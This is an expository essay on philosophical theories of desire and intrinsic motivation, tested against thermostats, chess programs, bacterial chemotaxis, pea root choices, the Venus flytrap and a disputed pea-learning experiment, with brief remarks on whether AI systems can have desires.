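# Desire and Intrinsic Motivation in Animals, Plants, People and Machines

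## What a desire is and how one could tell that something has one

A desire is a state that disposes whoever has it to bring something about. Someone who desires tea tends to make tea. She also tends to enjoy the thought of it, to keep coming back to that thought, and to think a cup would be a good idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) sorts the main theories by which of these effects they treat as essential. The choice of theory rarely matters for human beings, in whom the effects usually occur together, but it matters a good deal for animals, plants and machines, which may show only one or two of them.

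People naturally say that a thirsty dog, a thermostat and a chess program all "want" something, though few mean it literally of the thermostat. The dog goes to its bowl, finds it empty and tries the puddle in the yard. The thermostat, set to 20 degrees, switches on the heating when the room falls to 19. The chess program sacrifices its queen because this leads to checkmate four moves later. It is hard to say what the dog has that the other two lack, since the chess program looks further ahead than the dog and the thermostat corrects for disturbances very reliably.

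Philosophers since Elizabeth Anscombe have distinguished desires from beliefs by their "direction of fit". A belief should change to match the world, whereas the world should change to match a desire. In *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, Smith (1987) gave this metaphor a literal reading. A belief that something is so tends to disappear when its holder perceives that it is not so, while a desire for it tends to persist and to dispose its holder to make it so. A thermostat comes close to meeting this description, because its temperature reading changes with the room while its setting stays put and turns on the heating. Unless "perceives" means more than a sensor can do, the setting has the direction of fit of a desire.

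Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, raises a different objection to Smith's reading. Someone who believes that adultery is wrong would drop the belief if she found a decisive reason against it, as is typical of beliefs, but the belief also disposes her to be faithful. A single state can therefore be revised to fit the world with respect to one content and dispose someone to make the world fit another. Direction of fit is a useful first way to sort mental states, but it does not settle what a desire is.

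### Six theories

The most widely held theory defines desire by the actions it disposes one to take. For Michael Smith, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, traces the general picture to David Hume and notes that it defines desire by its role, without mentioning any particular feeling. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, call the view the main dogma of the subject, one that philosophers presuppose more often than they defend. The best-known objection is Warren Quinn's radioman, who turns on every radio he finds switched off. He does not want to hear anything, and he sees no point in what he does. He has the disposition, but it seems odd to say that he wants the radios on. An action theorist can concede this and add a further condition, such as a tendency to take pleasure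 in the result, and Smith's later work does give pleasure a larger part. Alternatively, the theorist can insist that radioman does have a desire, just a strange one. But lecture notes on Smith from MIT OpenCourseWare point out that if anything that gets a person to act counts as a desire, it becomes trivial that every action has a desire behind it.

Ruth Millikan and David Papineau hold that a desire is a state with the *function* of producing action, whether or not it produces any. Function here means selected function, the past effect that explains why a thing exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. This version handles Dennis Stampe's case of a nervous tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make her double fault. The belief makes her serve that way. She does not desire the double fault, and the function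 theorist can explain that producing double faults is not the function of such beliefs. Critics answer that a judgement of duty may also have the function of moving people to act, so the theory counts too many states as desires. The usual reply is that no belief can move anyone without help from a desire, but Bromwich disputes this.

Galen Strawson and Carolyn Morillo explain desire in terms of pleasure. For Strawson, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleased when it seems to have come about and displeased when it seems not to have. Morillo also identified episodes of pleasure with the brain's release of dopamine, a claim that is hard to maintain given later experiments that separate "wanting" from "liking". A more general objection is that pleasure looks like an effect of getting what one wants, and an effect cannot be the same thing as its cause. Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory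 of Desire*, replies that pleasure does not reduce to a satisfied desire. A depressed woman may want to go on watching a game, know that she is watching it, and feel nothing. He also places the pleasure earlier, arguing that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure in it when one *imagines* it. This definition covers people who lose interest the moment they learn they will get what they wanted.

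Stampe and Graham Oddie hold that to desire something is for it to appear good. Appearing good differs from being believed good, because a person can believe that exercise is good without its seeming good to her, just as a stick in water can look bent to someone who knows it is straight. Rats are a problem for this view, because they seem to want to get away from cats, but it is doubtful that they represent anything as good. Smithies, who has some sympathy with this family of views, suggests that an animal evaluates something by feeling pleasure in it, and needs no concept of value to do so. This reply relies on pleasure, so it is less help to anyone who wants to explain desire as apparent goodness without appealing to feeling.

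The learning theory comes from Fred Dretske and Timothy Schroeder, and Schroeder developed it further with Nomy Arpaly. A desire, on this account, is whatever makes an outcome count as a reward, and a reward is whatever sets off a certain kind of learning. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, describes the mechanism. The brain keeps two running estimates, the reward it expects at the next moment and the reward it is receiving now, and compares them:

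prediction error = received reward − expected reward

If an animal expected 2 units of reward and got 5, the prediction error is +3 and the behaviour that led to the reward becomes more likely, whereas if it expected 5 and got 2, the behaviour becomes less likely. Arpaly and Schroeder give the example of Juan, a novice dancer who steps back at the right moment and sees his partner smile. If his brain responds to the smile with a positive learning signal, then Juan wanted the smile, or the approval it showed.

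Many philosophers find this outlandish, because on Schroeder's view a creature could desire sunny days without feeling any better when the sun came out or being moved to do anything about it. He replies that desire is a natural kind, whose nature science has to discover, so its familiar effects may turn out to be inessential. Pober accepts this method but identifies desire with the expected reward, whereas Arpaly and Schroeder identify it with the received reward. Their argument that addiction corrupts a prediction without changing the addict's real desires depends on that choice.

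According to the holistic theories of David Lewis and Donald Davidson, to have a desire is to show enough of the features associated with desire, rather than any one in particular. Lewis looks for an inner state that plays enough of the causal roles. Davidson asks whether an interpreter could make good sense of the whole creature by crediting it with desires. The obvious objection is that nobody has said how much is enough. However, these theories easily allow for ordinary variation in a desire's effects. A parent does less for a child when sleepy or in low spirits, and nobody concludes that the parent wants the child's welfare less on those days.

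The theories come apart when a creature lacks feeling, movement or learning altogether.

| Theory | A creature that cannot feel | A creature that cannot move | A creature that cannot learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition to act | can desire | cannot | can |
| Function of producing action | can | only if its states still have that function, as in a paralysed animal | can, if evolution supplied the function |
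| Pleasure | cannot | can | can |
| Appearance of goodness | cannot, if appearances are conscious | can | can |
| Reward-based learning | can | can | cannot |
| Holistic | can, if enough else is present | can, though an interpreter has little to go on | can, if enough else is present |

Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures that are rooted to the ground, deeply interested in the weather and incapable of any behaviour. If they hope for sun, then action is not essential to desire. Someone who thinks desire must involve a disposition to act will say that they only wish for sun and do not desire it.

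Machines mostly fall in the first column, and most of what it lists can apply to them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) examines language agents, programs that store goals and plans as text and use a language model to act on them. It concludes that such programs can have beliefs and desires under almost all the theories it surveys. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines a desire as a representation of a target state, or a ranking of such states, and counts many AI systems as having them. It also notes the standard objection that talk of desires is just a useful way to describe devices that are really mechanisms. David Chalmers uses the term "quasi-desire" for cases where a system's behaviour can be interpreted as showing a desire, which leaves open whether the desire is real.

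### Wanting a thing for its own sake

An intrinsic desire is a desire for something at least partly for its own sake. An instrumental desire is a desire for something as a means to something else. A desire can be both. For example, a father may want his daughter to be well for her sake, and also because he sleeps badly when she is ill. Each instrumental desire depends on another desire, and this chain has to end somewhere, so a creature with any desires at all presumably has some intrinsic ones. Some intrinsic desires seem to be acquired. Nobody is born wanting the Columbus Blue Jackets to win at ice hockey, but some people seem to want that for its own sake. Psychological hedonists disagree, because they think the only intrinsic desire is for pleasure and that it is innate.

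Psychologists use *intrinsic motivation* to mean doing an activity for its own sake and not for a separate reward, which is different from having an intrinsic desire. A parent who sits up all night with a sick child acts on an intrinsic desire for the child's recovery, but has no intrinsic motivation to sit up. Someone who does crosswords for fun is intrinsically motivated in this sense, though a hedonist would still say that the crossword is a means to pleasure.

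The word "reward" causes similar confusion. In everyday speech it means a prize, but in learning theory it means any outcome or signal that makes the behaviour leading to it more likely in future. Such a reward can arise entirely inside the learner, so a child who explores a cupboard for no prize may still receive reward in the technical sense. The poster for *AI Alignment and Human Reward* proposes that internal rewards explain parts of intrinsic motivation.

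A *reward function* is the rule that sets how much reward each state or action brings. For a chess program that learns by playing, the programmers might write +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. This does not show that the program wants to win. Butlin (2021), in *AI alignment and human reward*, makes the same distinction in people, who have desires and preferences and, if they learn by reinforcement, a separate reward function. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* attributes the human reward function to evolution. It describes a reinforcement learner as an agent with desires plus a little demon that keeps adjusting them. The reward function belongs to the demon, and the agent's desires may match it closely or hardly at all.

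Training can also give a machine selected functions, since some of its inner states exist because of what they did in earlier trials. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, compares programs trained by reward with programs trained on examples of correct answers. Both meet Dretske's criteria for agency because they learn to produce outputs selectively in response to inputs. But Butlin calls only the reward-trained programs agents, arguing that only their training is sensitive to what an output is good for.

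### Three things "organic" might mean

People who doubt that machines can want anything often say that desire is organic. They may be making a claim about chemistry, organisation or consciousness, and evidence for one of these claims is seldom evidence for another.

As a claim about chemistry, it means that desire needs carbon compounds. None of the six theories mentions them. Even Schroeder's, which locates human desire in a particular dopamine circuit, gives the claim little support. Pober explains that the reward system is defined by the computation it performs, and that the circuit is how mammals happen to perform it. Someone defending the claim would have to show that no other material could perform the same computation.

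The more interesting claim is that desire depends on how living things are organised. A living thing keeps producing the parts and the boundary that make it up (autopoiesis) and holds variables such as temperature near a set value (homeostasis). A lump of sugar does neither, though it contains carbon, while a silicon organism, if one could exist, would do both. The talk abstract *Desire homuncularism*, which builds on work by Terrence Deacon, argues that complex desires about the world must be built out of simpler ones. It suggests that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, lacks this structure, and that this is why it seems to have no "skin in the game". This argument uses a *biological criterion* for desire, which requires some feature of living things, whereas a *functional criterion* depends only on what a state does.

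Strawson and Smithies defend the claim that desire requires consciousness. Strawson thinks that nothing can be about anything without consciousness. Smithies denies that zombies, philosophers' imaginary beings that behave like people but feel nothing, have desires. On either view, a machine that felt pleasure would qualify, but a living plant that felt nothing would not. Smithies also thinks that a conscious being that felt no pleasure or displeasure in any of its experiences would want nothing. A weaker position is that feeling separates genuine desires from mere compulsions like radioman's. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* finds existing accounts of that distinction unsatisfactory and offers two new ones. On both accounts, an AI system that can have desires at all can have genuine ones.

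### Six tests

No single observation settles whether something has a desire. Bennett (1991) points out in *How to read minds in behavior* that behaviour shows what an animal wants only if one already knows what it thinks. A dog scratching at the door may want to go out, or may believe that its owner is on the other side. The psychologists Heyes and Dickinson said that their criteria for when an animal's behaviour rests on beliefs and desires had pragmatic value but no logical force, because a sceptic can always save a rival explanation by changing some background assumption. The six questions below are also pragmatic tests. A system may pass some and fail others, and how much each result counts depends on the theory of desire.

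1. *Does the system reach one result by different means?* The dog tries the bowl and then the puddle. A thermostat wired to one heater has one thing it can do. This bears most directly on Smith's theory, and it screens out tics: a stutterer has a disposition to stutter but does not look for new ways of doing it.

2. *Does it stop when the result loses its value?* Psychologists call the experiment outcome devaluation. They make the result worthless, for instance by letting the animal have its fill, and watch whether the action that used to produce it stops. An animal that carries on is acting from habit. A chess program that searches ahead picks each move by the positions it leads to, so a change in how it scores those positions changes the move at once. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* argues that artificial learners which search ahead in a model of their environment may reasonably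 count as acting for reasons.

3. *Does getting the result drive learning?* For Dretske and Schroeder this question is the decisive one. The thermostat fails, having learned nothing from any winter. Chess programs differ among themselves: some learned from millions of their own games and some follow rules that people wrote, and a program of the learning sort may stop learning on the day its makers release it.

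4. *Does it feel anything?* On a pleasure theory a "no" here ends the inquiry. It is also the question with the poorest evidence, since the case for the dog rests on its likeness to human beings in body and behaviour, and the likeness thins out quickly as one moves away from mammals.

5. *Where did the goal come from?* Evolution gave the dog its thirst, though philosophers argue over whether a drive such as thirst or hunger is a desire or only a bodily need. A person turned the thermostat's dial. Millikan and Papineau make the history essential. An action theorist can ignore it, because a disposition is the same disposition however it arose.

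6. *Does failure threaten the system itself?* A dog that finds no water dies within days. The thermostat survives a cold house, and the chess program can lose every game it plays and start the next one unharmed. None of the six theories requires a "yes" here, but those who tie desire to life think it the most important question of all.

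## Bacteria that swim toward food

*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, swims toward sugars and amino acids and away from some harmful chemicals. Biologists call this behaviour chemotaxis, and in *E. coli* they have traced it from the receptors in the cell's membrane to the motors that propel the cell. Enactivist philosophers use it as their standard example of how value begins with life, so it is a good case for asking how simple a living thing can be and still want something.

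### Runs, tumbles and a four-second memory

*E. coli* is about a thousandth of a millimetre wide and swims by rotating about six thin filaments, its flagella. When they turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a "run", which lasts about a second on average. When they turn clockwise, they work against each other and the cell "tumbles" for about a tenth of a second, then sets off again in a roughly random direction. According to Berg (1988), in *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis*, runs that happen to lead toward more of an attractant last longer, while runs that lead away from it last about as long as usual. The cell therefore drifts toward food without ever turning to face it, which is why the review *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* prefers the word "chemokinesis", which implies no steering.

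To extend the right runs, the cell has to detect whether the concentration is rising, which it must do by comparing the present with the recent past. Comparing its front with its back would not work, because a swimming cell always absorbs more molecules in front, so every direction would seem to be an improvement. If the cell averaged over too short a time, random fluctuations in the number of molecules arriving would hide any real change. If it averaged for much longer than a second, it would have tumbled several times, and the result would apply to a direction it was no longer swimming in.

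Segall, Block and Berg (1986), in *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, measured the comparison. They fixed cells to glass by a single flagellum, so that the cell body turned instead of the filament, and gave them very short pulses of an attractant from a fine pipette. After a pulse, counterclockwise rotation (the running direction) became more likely for about a second and then less likely than usual for about three. The two effects were equal in size, which means that the cell responds to a difference:

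signal = average concentration over the last second − average over the three seconds before

Suppose the concentration is steady at 10 units. Both averages are 10 and the signal is zero, however rich the water is. If instead the concentration has been rising by 1 unit a second and has just reached 10, the averages are 9.5 and 7.5, the signal is +2, and the run goes on for longer. (The real weighting varies within each period, which this example ignores.)

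*Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Hazelbauer, 2012) describes two chemical processes, one fast and one slow, that produce this difference. The fast process starts at the receptors, which control an enzyme, CheA. CheA passes phosphate groups to a small protein, CheY. When CheY carries phosphate, it binds to the motors and makes them turn clockwise, so the cell tumbles. An attractant that binds to a receptor inhibits CheA, so less CheY carries phosphate and the cell keeps running.

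The slow process keeps a cell in rich water from running long after its surroundings have stopped improving. One enzyme, CheR, attaches methyl groups to the receptors, and another, CheB, removes them. While an attractant is bound, methylation increases and gradually returns CheA to its earlier level of activity. Methylation lags behind the concentration by a few seconds, so it serves as a record of what the concentration was. Segall and colleagues confirmed methylation's role with mutants that could neither add nor remove methyl groups normally. These cells weighted the last second much as ordinary cells do, but did not compare it with the seconds before. After a small step in concentration, they did not adapt within the observation time of up to 12 seconds.

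The system is very sensitive but rather inefficient. Berg estimated that when one more of a cell's 600 or so aspartate receptors binds a molecule, the way the cell's motors turn changes noticeably. When he simulated 100 cells for ten minutes each, they climbed the gradient at 1.7 micrometres per second, about 8% of their swimming speed. He jokingly labelled the internal signal "happiness" and compared the tracks on his screen to a bloodhound following a scent.

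### How sugar becomes food

The enactive account starts from a point that Hans Jonas made in the 1960s. A stone continues to exist without doing anything, but an organism must keep exchanging matter with its surroundings to survive. It is therefore always at risk of dying, and it has needs. Francisco Varela, who had introduced the idea of autopoiesis with Humberto Maturana, at first agreed with him that living systems have no purposes. He later changed his mind and, with Andreas Weber, combined Jonas's argument with his own work in biology.

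His example was a bacterium swimming toward sugar. Sucrose has a certain structure and energy content, but it is food only for something that can use it to keep itself going. Evan Thompson, who developed the view further, calls this *sense-making*: by producing and maintaining itself, an organism makes the things around it matter as good or bad for it, which they otherwise would not. On this view, things could already be good or bad for the first cells, so value does not require brains or feelings.

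It is hard to deny that sugar is good for a bacterium. But the argument from self-production gives no obvious way to get from there to the claim that things are good or bad *to* a bacterium, in the way that a bad smell is unpleasant to a person, and one can still doubt that they are.

Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, raised a different problem from inside the school. Self-production is all or nothing. A thriving cell and a cell about to collapse both count as producing themselves, so self-production alone distinguishes living from dead but not better from worse. A cell might also survive a shortage passively, just by being tough. Di Paolo therefore added a second condition, *adaptivity*. The organism must be able to distinguish changes that move it toward the limits of its survival from changes that move it away, and it must act to reverse the dangerous ones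 before it reaches those limits. Without adaptivity, worsening surroundings would make no difference to what the organism does.

*Living systems*, a critique of the enactive approach, names Varela, Thompson and Di Paolo as its most notable proponents. Some enactivists also use the account to argue that present-day machines cannot want anything. With Di Paolo's condition added, biologists can test the account in bacteria by checking whether a cell's swimming depends on how well the cell is doing.

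### Attractants that do the cell no good

For a long time, the evidence seemed to show that *E. coli*'s attraction to a chemical does not depend on whether the chemical benefits it. The biochemist Julius Adler reported in 1969 that the bacteria gathered around close chemical relatives of the sugar galactose that they could not metabolise. Mutants unable to metabolise galactose, or even to take it up in quantity, still swam toward it. Some chemicals that the bacteria consume in large amounts did not attract them, and other mutants had lost their attraction to a chemical but could still live on it. Adler showed that the bacteria were responding to the compound itself. Hazelbauer, who was a student in Adler's laboratory at the time, writes that biologists had commonly supposed that bacteria respond to the benefit a compound provides.

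This is awkward for the enactive account. If a useless molecule attracts the cell because it fits a receptor, then sugar attracts the cell for the same reason, not because it is food. A defender might answer that the receptors evolved because the molecules that fit them usually nourished the cell's ancestors. That is probably true, but it explains the value of sugar by selected function, which depends on history, while the enactivists wanted to explain it by what the cell is doing now to keep itself alive.

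Adler's result counts more against the claim that bacteria want nourishment than against the claim that they have desires at all. People enjoy calorie-free sweeteners, and nobody concludes that they do not want sweet things.

*A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) answers Adler with later evidence and a simulation. The best evidence comes from another bacterium, *Azospirillum brasilense*. Chemicals similar to its attractants do not attract it if it cannot metabolise them. When experimenters block its metabolism of one attractant, it stops swimming toward that attractant but still swims toward the others. When it already has something else to live on, it stops swimming toward any of the attractants tested. There is similar evidence for *E. coli*, but less of it. Adler had found that glycerol does not attract *E. coli*, which uses it heavily,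 but Igor Zhulin and his collaborators later saw *E. coli* swim toward glycerol at similar concentrations. Its movement toward oxygen also depends on its using the oxygen.

The simulated bacteria have no receptors. Each contains a single self-sustaining reaction, in which a catalyst uses two resources to make more of itself and breaks down if the supply fails. The more catalyst a bacterium contains, the more often it tumbles, so a starving bacterium wanders and a well-fed one stays where it is. This rule was enough to gather 100 bacteria around a source of food. When Egbert and colleagues spread a second food evenly through the space, the bacteria no longer gathered at the first. When they set up two sources and halfway through added a chemical that blocked the use of one, the bacteria left that source and stayed at the other. A poison drove the bacteria away, although they could detect it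 only through its effect on their metabolism. In one run, a resource attracted only bacteria that had earlier passed through a strip containing a chemical they needed in order to use that resource.

Egbert and colleagues present their simulation as a proof of concept, not a model of the mechanism in real bacteria. They chose the energies of the reactions by hand, partly to produce the effects they were interested in, and the simulated bacteria never use up their food. The model shows that a cell could, in principle, respond to what a chemical does for it without any dedicated sensor. One candidate for a real mechanism involves fumarate, an ordinary product of metabolism. Fumarate acts directly on the flagellar motor and makes tumbling more likely, as the catalyst does in the simulation, but as of 2010 nobody had tested whether any bacterium steers this way.

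In another paper titled *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, Egbert (2013) found in simulations that simple forms of either system alone fail to keep a cell alive in some situations, and that a simple switch can combine the two. *E. coli* seems to have both systems but to rely mostly on the receptor system. *A. brasilense* would therefore have been a better example for the enactivists, because its swimming does seem to depend on whether a chemical is sustaining the cell.

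### More than a thermostat?

Some of the differences between the bacterium's system and the cruder fixed-setting thermostat are matters of engineering. An engineer could build a thermostat that responds to the rate of change of temperature. The methylation system also resembles a thermostat, since it returns CheA to a standard level of activity after each disturbance. Chemists have made self-propelled synthetic particles that follow gradients, so following a gradient does not require life either.

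A more interesting difference is that the bacterium's behaviour helps to keep the bacterium alive, whereas a thermostat does not maintain its own wiring by heating the room. *Costs and Benefits of Motility in E. coli* (2020), from the Max Planck Institute for Terrestrial Microbiology, reports that the bacterium puts more of its resources into motility when food is scarce, even where there is no gradient to follow. It suggests that the cell is preparing in advance. This need not involve foresight, since natural selection could have produced a rule that makes the cell build more flagella when it grows slowly.

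The philosopher Fermín Fulda rejects the choice between "mere machine" and "little mind". In *Bacteria Cognition and Natural Agency* (2013) he questioned the assumption that goal-directed behaviour requires a desire, which represents the goal, and a belief, which represents the means to it. In 2017 he argued that bacteria are too adaptable to be automata but lack a thinking agent's open-ended responsiveness to reasons. He defines agency as the capacity to respond to affordances, which are the opportunities for action that an organism's surroundings offer it. Agency in this sense comes in degrees, and bacteria have a little of it. His argument does not depend on bacteria having desires, so someone can accept it and still deny that *E. coli* wants sugar.

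There are good reasons to deny that the bacterium desires food. Berg describes an experiment from 1974 in which enzymes produced an attractant evenly throughout the liquid. All the runs became longer, even though no direction was better than any other. The cells were following a rule to keep going while things improve, although it gave them no advantage here. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the cell represents where food is, or food that it does not yet have. The amount of CheY carrying phosphate reflects what has just happened outside and also sets the rate of tumbling, so one state plays the roles of both belief and desire. In a dog, the two can be separated. A thirsty dog that believes there is water in a puddle goes to it, while a dog that has the same belief but has just drunk stays where it is.

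*A. brasilense* comes closer, because the same chemical may or may not attract it, depending on what its metabolism can do with the chemical. This slightly resembles passing an outcome devaluation test, but the bacterium is responding to the chemical's current effect on it. It shows no sign of expecting a result and giving up on it beforehand.

The bacterium's signal partly resembles the prediction error in the learning theory of desire, since both are differences between two running values. But a prediction error changes what an animal does on later occasions, whereas in *E. coli* a positive signal prolongs the current run, and its effect is gone a few seconds later. Bacteria do respond more strongly to some sugars after growing on them, but that change results from exposure to the sugar, even if the cell did nothing to obtain it.

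Millikan and Papineau's theory, based on function, makes the strongest case that bacteria have desires. Evolution gave phosphorylated CheY the function of making the cell tumble. But if that is enough for a desire, it is a desire to tumble, and it is hard to see how a desire for sugar would follow from it.

An enactivist can reply that these theories all take human desire as their model, and that the bacterium has the simple concern for itself from which desire later evolved. That may be right about how desire evolved, but a precursor of desire need not itself be desire. Eyes evolved from patches of light-sensitive cells, and such a patch can guide an animal toward light without forming an image.

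## Plants that choose where to grow

Plants can grow toward food, though they cannot swim toward it as *E. coli* does. A pea plant with roots in two pots can grow more new roots in one pot than in the other, and biologists use the difference as a measure of the plant's preference. In 2016 Efrat Dener, Alex Kacelnik and Hagai Shemesh used this measure to test whether peas respond to risk.

### Two pots with the same average

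The experiment needs plants with two equal roots. *The Effects of Nutrient Dynamics on Root Patch Choice*, an earlier study of peas, describes how to grow them. Researchers remove the tip of a seedling's first root, let two equal roots develop, and put each in its own pot. Shemesh told The Wire that having one plant in both environments removes the noise caused by differences between plants.

Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh first confirmed that peas grew more roots in the richer of two pots. Then they gave both pots the same average concentration of nutrients, but kept one pot constant and let the other vary. After three months, according to Taylor's *Evidence of Risk Assessment in Plants Reported*, the researchers weighed the roots in each pot. Oxford University's *Not so pea-brained after all! Pea plants demonstrate ability to 'gamble'* reports that the plants grew more roots in the variable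 pot when the average was below 0.01 grams per litre, and more in the constant pot when it was 0.15 grams per litre or higher. *Beyond average*, an earlier conference abstract about an experiment of the same design, reports that plants low on energy grew 25% more root in the variable pot, while plants with plenty grew 58% more in the constant one.

This is a sensible policy for anything that needs a minimum to survive. Suppose a pea needs 10 units of nutrients in a season. The constant pot supplies 9, and the variable pot supplies either 6 or 12 with equal chances, so it also averages 9. A plant that relies on the constant pot certainly dies, while one that relies on the variable pot has an even chance of living. If each pot supplied 3 more units, the constant pot would supply 12 and the plant would certainly live, while the variable pot would supply 9 or 15 and the plant would die half the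 time.

Biologists call this the energy budget rule and developed it for animals. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* reports that small songbirds called yellow-eyed juncos preferred a feeder with a fluctuating number of seeds when they were short of energy and a steady feeder when they were not. It adds that the preference should disappear at very low and very high budgets. In the example, the choice of pot would not affect survival at those extremes, because the plant would die even in a good season if both pots averaged 4 units and live even in a bad one if both averaged 20.

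A plant could follow this policy without detecting variation, with each root responding only to the fertiliser around it at the time. Suppose that at low concentrations each extra unit of fertiliser adds more growth than the last, so that 1 unit produces 1 gram of root, 2 units produce 4 grams and 3 units produce 9. A pot that stays at 2 units then produces 4 grams, while a pot that alternates between 1 and 3 produces an average of 5. At high concentrations, each extra unit may add less growth than the last. If 10 units produce 10 grams, 20 produce 15 and 30 produce 17, a pot that stays at 20 units produces 15 grams, while a pot that alternates between 10 and 30 produces an average of 13.5.

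The researchers leave this open as one possibility. Kacelnik says in Oxford's announcement that they do not know how the plants sense variance, or even whether pea physiology is specifically adapted to respond to risk. He told The Wire that nutrients have one effect at each root ending and another on the plant as a whole, and that the two together must produce the right response. Shemesh guessed that plants have a collection of simple rules of the form "if X happens, do Y".

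The peas adjust their growth well to their circumstances. But the experiment doesn't distinguish a state that represents where the nutrients are from a state that makes the plant pursue them, which was also the problem with *E. coli*. No plant in the studies described here has passed a test of outcome devaluation.

### A trap that counts to five

The Venus flytrap grows in poor soil and gets much of its nutrition from insects. Each leaf ends in a two-lobed trap with six trigger hairs. An insect that bends a hair sets off an action potential, an electrical pulse much like those in nerve cells.

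Böhm, Scherzer and colleagues (2016), in *The Venus Flytrap Dionaea muscipula Counts Prey-Induced Action Potentials*, investigated what each further electrical pulse does. The trap stays open after one pulse, but snaps shut in a fraction of a second if another follows within 15 to 20 seconds. A trapped cricket keeps hitting the hairs, and in five recordings the traps fired an average of 63 pulses in the first hour. The researchers then touched the hairs by hand, up to 60 times an hour. Four hours after the first touch, they measured which genes had become active. Two pulses were enough to switch on signalling by jasmonic acid, a hormone that plants produce when something touches or wounds them. It took five to switch on the genes for digestive enzymes and the gene for a channel that takes up sodium from the prey. With more pulses, the channel gene's activity rose up to 60-fold.

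The count presumably saves the plant from making enzymes for a raindrop or a dead leaf. It is not perfectly strict. *A single touch can provide sufficient mechanical stimulation* puts the usual interval at about 30 seconds but reports that one touch can be enough.

The mechanism behind the flytrap's "counting" is a chain of chemical steps, which Böhm and colleagues could start or stop partway along. When they sprayed the active form of the hormone on open traps, the traps slowly closed and secreted digestive fluid although nothing had touched them. When they blocked the hormone's action, even 60 pulses did not activate the genes. Ordinary plants use much the same pathway when insects chew them, and it switches on some similar enzymes for defence. *How (not) to Talk to a Plant* describes the flytrap using automata theory, the mathematics of simple machines that step from one state to another,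 and writes the pulses as strings of 0s and 1s.

The hand-touched traps prepared to digest food that wasn't there. Like the bacteria that went on longer runs when the attractant rose everywhere at once, they followed a rule that usually works but didn't in that situation. A person who wants dinner can also be fooled, so the mistake alone does not rule out desire. But the touches explain everything the trap did, without any need for a desire for insects. Flytraps do have something a little like hunger, because starving plants give off a fruity scent that attracts insects.

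### Can a pea learn?

Dretske and Schroeder's theory ties desire to reward-based learning, which implies that a plant that cannot learn has no desires, however well it grows. An experiment in which peas seemed to learn as Pavlov's dogs did is therefore unusually important.

Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Learning by Association in Plants*, grew pea seedlings in the dark, each inside a Y-shaped tube. Three times a day for three days, they blew a fan down one arm and then turned on a blue light, always in the same arm as the fan for some seedlings and always in the opposite arm for others. They kept changing the arms so that only the fan predicted where the light would be. On the fourth day, as the seedlings reached the fork, 26 of them got the fan without the light. The researchers placed the fan so that it predicted light in the arm that had not been lit last. The other 19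 seedlings got neither fan nor light.

All 19 undisturbed seedlings grew toward where the light had last been. Of those exposed to the fan, 62% in one group and 69% in the other grew where the fan predicted light. In a second experiment, most of the seedlings trained during their own daytime again grew where the fan predicted light, but only 47% and 20% did so in two groups trained at other phases of their daily cycle. Gagliano and colleagues concluded that peas learn by association and that their metabolic needs affect when they do.

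With 13 seedlings in each group, the percentages represent only 8 and 9 plants, which chance could easily produce. The case for learning in the first experiment rests on the contrast with the undisturbed seedlings. Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, points out that the fan might have caused this contrast by interfering with growth toward the light, so that the plants grew at random.

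Markel repeated the experiment with larger groups and had an independent observer score the plants without knowing how each had been treated. The fan made no significant difference, either when it had shared an arm with the light (61 tested plants against 60 undisturbed ones, p = 0.335) or when the two had been in opposite arms (42 against 40, p = 0.387). But unlike Gagliano's, Markel's undisturbed plants had only a slight tendency to grow toward where the light had last been. Markel excluded about 40% of all the plants because they grew too fast or too slowly.

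Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, replied that the replication could not have worked because Markel's light did not reliably attract peas, whereas Pavlov needed food that reliably made dogs salivate. They suspected that light had leaked between closely spaced tubes in a small cabinet. Markel (2020), in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, conceded that the weak response made learning harder to detect, but argued that the leaked light was faint compared with the light inside each tube. Markel found it surprising that an hour of light had determined which way every one of Gagliano's undisturbed plants grew, even though earlier light had come from the other side. Experiments on growth toward light generally use at least three hours of light, all from one direction.

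Gagliano and colleagues are right that an ineffective light makes a poor test of learning. It also makes a poor test of whether the fan interferes with growth toward the light, so Markel's extra controls, which found no interference, do not settle that question. But the best evidence for a very surprising claim is still a small, unreplicated result. *Debunking a myth* cites Adelman's review of earlier experiments on plant learning, mostly from the 1960s, which found that nobody had replicated any of the positive results. Some biologists still present the 2016 experiment as a demonstration of plant learning, as *Vegetal memory through the lens of transcriptomic changes* does.

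Even a successful replication would not provide all the evidence Dretske and Schroeder need. Gagliano and colleagues reported classical learning, in which an animal comes to respond to a new stimulus because it accompanies one the animal already responds to. In operant learning, an animal changes its behaviour because of the results, as when a rat learns to press a lever for food. The peas got light in every training session whatever they did, so the experiment could show that light drives some learning, but not that light makes a seedling more likely to repeat the growth that led to it. That would be awkward to test in a Y-shaped tube, because a seedling reaches the fork only once.

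### Whether plants have minds

The philosophers Paco Calvo and Miguel Segundo-Ortin argue that plant behaviour is flexible enough for scientists to take plant cognition, and even plant sentience, seriously. The botanist Lincoln Taiz and his colleagues reply that plants neither have nor need consciousness. The two sides agree about many of the observations, and the recent *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* concludes that they disagree mainly about interpretation and words. For example, when an insect wounds a leaf of thale cress, waves of calcium travel to distant leaves and switch on their defences. Nobody seriously disputes this, but some call it cognitive information processing and others call it sophisticated physiology without a mind.

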